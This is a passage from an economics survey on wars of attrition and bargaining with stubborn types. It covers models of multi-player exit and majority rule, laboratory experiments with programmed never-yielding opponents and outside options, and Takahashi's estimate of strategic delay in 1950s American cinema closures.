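If players who have quit bear only a fraction c of the cost that active players bear per unit of time, the contest must slow down by a factor of 1/c after each exit. A player who is about to lose then bears the same total cost by staying through a short stretch at the full rate as by quitting and waiting through a longer one at the reduced rate. Suppose three players compete for one prize, their values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and c is one half. On average, the stage before the first exit then lasts 1/24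 of a unit of time, and the final contest between two players lasts 1/4.

As c approaches zero, the K − 1 players with the lowest values leave almost immediately, even though nobody else knows their values, and the remaining N + 1 fight until one more leaves. This describes only the limit, since Levin notes that the game has no symmetric equilibrium when c is exactly zero.

Bulow and Klemperer's model has no uncompromising types. Levin states its uniqueness result only for symmetric equilibria, in which players with the same value behave alike. This restriction excludes by assumption the asymmetric equilibria that uncompromising types would have to eliminate. Kambe leaves open what would happen if several members had to exit a group that includes uncompromising types.

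### When it matters who concedes

In Kambe's model, players who have not conceded get the same benefit whoever volunteers. This is not true when a majority can reach a deal and leave someone out. *Multilateral War of Attrition with Majority Rule* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Niu, 2023) analyses a chair who needs the agreement of only one of two competing players. These two can concede only to the chair, who can concede to either of them. Whoever is left out gets nothing. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, by contrast, a settlement with one opponent does not shut out the other.

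When all demands are known and nobody is uncompromising, there is always an equilibrium in which both competing players concede immediately, because each fears that the other will concede first. If the chair demands 0.6, each then has an even chance of getting 0.4. Delay is possible only if the two competing players make exactly the same demand, in which case there are many equilibria with delay. In some of them, the competing players take turns holding out, each conceding at a rate near zero while the other concedes.

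Adding uncompromising types might not help players here as it does elsewhere. Eraslan and colleagues point out that a player known for stubbornness is an unattractive partner when another is available. A reputation for accepting a small share can then be more valuable, because others prefer to deal with that player. Eraslan and colleagues also describe a three-player model by Ma with majority rule. In it, a player who becomes known as uncompromising is certain to be left out, and the threat of exclusion makes rational players settle immediately.

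## Evidence from experiments and from firms leaving markets

The models with uncompromising types make three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

- People imitate opponents who never yield.
- The player in the weaker position makes the initial concession.
- Behaviour follows the model's single equilibrium, including its concession rates and the length of its contests.

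Laboratory experiments support the claim about imitation, at least when everyone knows what a stubborn opponent demands. There is much less evidence on who makes the initial concession, and the length of contests often differs from the equilibrium prediction.

Field data rarely reveal z_1 and z_2, because negotiators who could give in have an incentive to hide it. In a laboratory, an experimenter can program some computer players never to yield and tell participants how common these players are.

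### Bargaining against computers that never yield

*Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tests Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. According to *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022), each pair of players in that experiment made one round of demands, and if the demands clashed, both players then chose repeatedly between insisting and giving in.

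People copied the computers' demands and made high demands more often when computers were present. But they demanded too much too often, and their conflicts lasted longer than the theory predicts. The direction of these effects supports the model, but their size is evidence against people playing its equilibrium. The long conflicts could mean that people concede too slowly or that too few concede at the start. They could also mean that some human participants were stubborn, which would make the true chance of an uncompromising opponent higher than the programmed one.

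Some participants opened by asking for only what the computers' demands would leave them, which looks like an initial concession. Embrey and colleagues, however, attribute opening claims of a third to a wish to avoid conflict, which could affect either player. The theory predicts which player concedes at the start and how often.

*Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, by Malik, Mihm and colleagues, reports another experiment based on Abreu and Gul's model. Men imitated the stubborn types more than women did when players did not know each other's gender, but the difference disappeared when they knew. This also supports the prediction that players imitate stubborn types, though the model does not explain why people with the same incentives and information would differ in this way.

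### Adding an outside option

Heggedal and colleagues tested Compte and Jehiel's prediction that an outside option better than conceding removes the reason to imitate an uncompromising player. Two people took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10 per cent after each round. In some versions, all participants knew they had a 25 per cent chance of meeting a robot that always demanded 70 per cent and never took less. In some versions, either player could also end the bargaining, which gave each of them a third of the remaining pie.

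A player who gives in to the robot's demand gets 30 per cent, which is less than a third, so rational players should not imitate the robot. They should agree at once, with the proposer getting about 53 per cent.

The experiment had 392 participants in Oslo and Copenhagen, who played 2,180 games in seven versions. The table shows the four main versions, excluding each participant's first three games and the robots' own demands. The delays are for pairs of humans.

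| Version | Participants | Opening demands above two thirds | Average delay (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, no outside option | 96 | About 45% | 1.6 |
| Robots and outside option | 96 | 13% | 0.3 |
| No robots, no outside option | 40 | 11% | About 0.9 |
| No robots, outside option | 40 | 10% | About 0.3 |

With robots present, adding the outside option reduced the share of opening demands for exactly 70 per cent from 45 to 13 per cent. Convenience does not explain the difference, because participants could make this demand with a single click in every version. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 33 to 36 per cent of people in the version with robots but no outside option were imitating the robots. They count the remaining 10 to 13 per cent as stubborn in their own right, because people made such demands about as often when doing so could not benefit them.

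That label may be too strong. In games with no robots and no outside option, only half of those who opened by demanding more than two thirds demanded more than two thirds again if the game reached the third round. An uncompromising type in Abreu and Gul's model would always have done so.

Other people did not seem to imitate these stubborn humans. When there were no robots, the outside option made almost no difference to the share of high demands, although theory predicts more high demands without that option. A small effect could have gone undetected with only 40 participants in each version, but there was no effect as large as the imitation of robots.

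Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people imitate only if they share a view of what a stubborn opponent demands. They tried to create such a view without robots by allowing only demands of 50 or 70 per cent. The share of demands for 70 per cent rose by 15 percentage points, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of two tests. In another version, telling players after each game whether their opponent had been a robot changed the share of robot-like demands by less than one percentage point, so hiding that they were human was not people's main reason for imitating robots. The experiment did not measure beliefs directly, so the shared-view explanation is plausible but unproven.

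Abreu and Gul's equilibrium is unique for a given, commonly known distribution of uncompromising types. Without robots, more than half of opening demands were above one half and no more than two thirds. Heggedal and colleagues note that such demands could fit various equilibria, depending on what people believed about stubborn opponents. An observer who does not know those beliefs cannot tell which equilibrium to expect, which makes it hard to apply the uniqueness results outside the laboratory.

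The outside option did not reduce waste overall. As predicted, people almost always left when the offer was worth less than leaving, but many also left when it was worth more. When robots were in the pool, 18 per cent of games between humans ended with the responder leaving immediately. These responders faced an average demand of 65 per cent. Accepting it would have given them 35 per cent, slightly more than leaving did.

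A concern for fairness can explain this. Suppose a responder values a smaller share at its size minus the gap between the two shares. An offer of 40 per cent is then worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, while leaving is worth a third, because each player gets a third and there is no gap. This responder would reject any demand above about 56 per cent. Each exit destroys a third of the pie, and these losses cancelled the gain from quicker agreements. With robots and the outside option, pairs lost 11 per cent of the pie on average, not significantly different from the loss without the outside option. In games that ended in agreement, they lost only 2 per cent.

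In immediate agreements, proposers received 53 per cent on average, exactly the predicted share. But this is so close to an equal split that it gives little reason to prefer the equilibrium explanation to a simple norm of fairness.

The experiment also does not really test the prediction about which player makes the initial concession. Both players had the same discount rate, outside option and chance of being matched with a robot, so only the order of proposals distinguished them. To test the prediction, an experimenter would have to make one side stronger, for example by making the pie shrink faster for the other.

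### Quitting earlier than predicted

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, ran wars of attrition with no programmed opponents. In their main version, two people watched a clock while their costs rose, and the first to press a button conceded a 100-point prize to the other. Each person's cost per second was private and changed from round to round. In several sessions, it was equally likely to be any amount between 2.2 and 4.4 points.

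The 282 participants, most of whom played 24 rounds, quit later when their costs were lower, as theory predicts. But they generally quit too early. With costs between 2.2 and 4.4, they stayed about 18 per cent less time on average than in the symmetric equilibrium, and the two players together spent 21 per cent less.

Inexperience does not seem to explain the shortfall in quitting times, since behaviour showed no trend over the rounds. Cooperation between partners does not seem to explain it either, since people who met a new opponent every round behaved much like those who kept the same opponent for six rounds. Hörisch and Kirchkamp also ran a version in which players chose their quitting times in advance and the computer immediately worked out the result. The shortfall was then only 8 per cent and not statistically significant. Risk aversion would shorten fights, but it cannot alone explain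 the difference between the two versions, because they are strategically the same. Hörisch and Kirchkamp say they do not know why the running clock matters.

Fights could also be shorter if players suspect that some opponents would never quit. The next table compares the equilibrium used in the experiment with the one that would result if each player had a 10 per cent chance of being uncompromising.

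| Cost per second (points) | Equilibrium quitting time (seconds) | Quitting time with a 10% chance of an uncompromising type (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 3.3 | 18.4 | 15.9 |
| 2.4 | 81.4 | 56.2 |

The reductions range from 11 to 31 per cent, so a modest suspicion could produce a shortfall of about the size observed. It would also make quitting times respond less to costs, as they did in the experiment. But Hörisch and Kirchkamp did not measure participants' beliefs about their opponents, and the same suspicion should have shortened fights equally in both versions. The results neither confirm nor rule out a role for uncompromising types, and they provide no evidence about imitation.

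The experiments test more directly whether people follow an equilibrium, but only the symmetric one. When players generally quit early, their behavior does not match the asymmetric equilibria either, because in those one player holds out longer than in the symmetric equilibrium.

Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004) studied a contest in which three people knew each other's costs and waited for one to volunteer. Hörisch and Kirchkamp report that someone volunteers immediately in the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, but that participants waited substantially longer. This is evidence against a prediction of immediate concession. The game had no programmed types, but some delay could have been rational if participants thought that others might never volunteer.

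People fought longer than predicted in the bargaining experiment by Embrey and colleagues but less than predicted in the contests run by Hörisch and Kirchkamp, so the two kinds of experiment give no simple rule for correcting the theory.

### Cinemas in a declining market

American cinemas lost much of their audience to television in the 1950s. Most had a single screen and mainly fixed costs, so they could do little except stay open or close. *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2015) uses their closures to estimate that competition delayed exit by an average of 2.7 years, compared with the closure dates that would have maximised the industry's total profit.

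An earlier version, Takahashi (2013), covers 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties that each had no more than ten cinemas in 1949. By 1955, 1,836 of the cinemas had closed. The model extends Fudenberg and Tirole's duopoly model to markets with more than two cinemas. Only a cinema's owner knows how much they would gain by closing it, including the fixed costs they would save. When one cinema closes, the others earn more and their owners revise their plans.

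Uniqueness depends on the same kind of condition as in Fudenberg and Tirole's duopoly model. Takahashi assumes that some cinemas could earn more by staying open than by closing, even if no rival ever left and demand fell to its eventual low. There is therefore a positive probability that no cinema in a county ever has to close, and that possibility determines how the contest ends.

Takahashi's uniqueness result covers only symmetric equilibria, in which cinemas with the same private value plan to close at the same time. There is no formal proof that such an equilibrium always exists, so he computes one numerically for each set of parameters. In his model, cinemas in a county differ only in their private values, partly because the records often lack seat counts and addresses. Myatt's results suggest that if some cinemas looked weaker to their rivals, they might have left sooner.

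The estimation relies on a unique equilibrium because it compares the recorded closing dates with the single distribution predicted by each set of assumed costs and demand. With many equilibria, the same costs and demand could predict many distributions. Takahashi therefore assumes that cinemas played the symmetric equilibrium and does not test whether they did.

Takahashi infers strategic waiting indirectly, using the number of cinemas in 1949 to estimate how much competition reduced profits, and closures in counties with a single cinema to estimate how quickly demand fell. Takahashi then calculates when competing cinemas would have closed without strategic waiting and compares this with the actual closures. The share of cinemas that closed in the first three years helps to separate the effect of waiting from the direct effect of competition on profits.

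Some patterns in the records fit a war of attrition. In about 74 per cent of counties with at least two closures, the second followed the first within two years. The model can produce such clusters because in a two-cinema market only the first closure is delayed. The survivor has no one left to outlast, so it closes when staying open is no longer worthwhile. But a sudden local fall in demand would also close several cinemas together, and Takahashi allows for this in the estimates.

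Takahashi attributes 96.3 per cent of the 2.7-year delay to cinemas ignoring the extra profit that their closure would bring to rivals. This would happen even if all costs were public and no cinema ever ran at a loss. Only the other 3.7 per cent, or about five weeks, comes from a war of attrition in the sense used for the birds, in which cinemas don't know each other's costs and stay open at a loss in the hope that a rival will close first. In markets with two cinemas, this part of the delay is about eight weeks.

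Delay from both causes cost the industry 4.9 per cent of total profits in the median market, and uncertainty about rivals accounted for 4.5 per cent of that cost. These figures cover only the cinemas' losses. The effect on society may differ because customers may have benefited from having more cinemas.

Takahashi calculates that if demand were steady, uncertainty about rivals would delay closures by about 1.06 years, more than ten times as long as in the actual market. Falling demand shortens the delay because waiting becomes more expensive and the winner has less time to profit.
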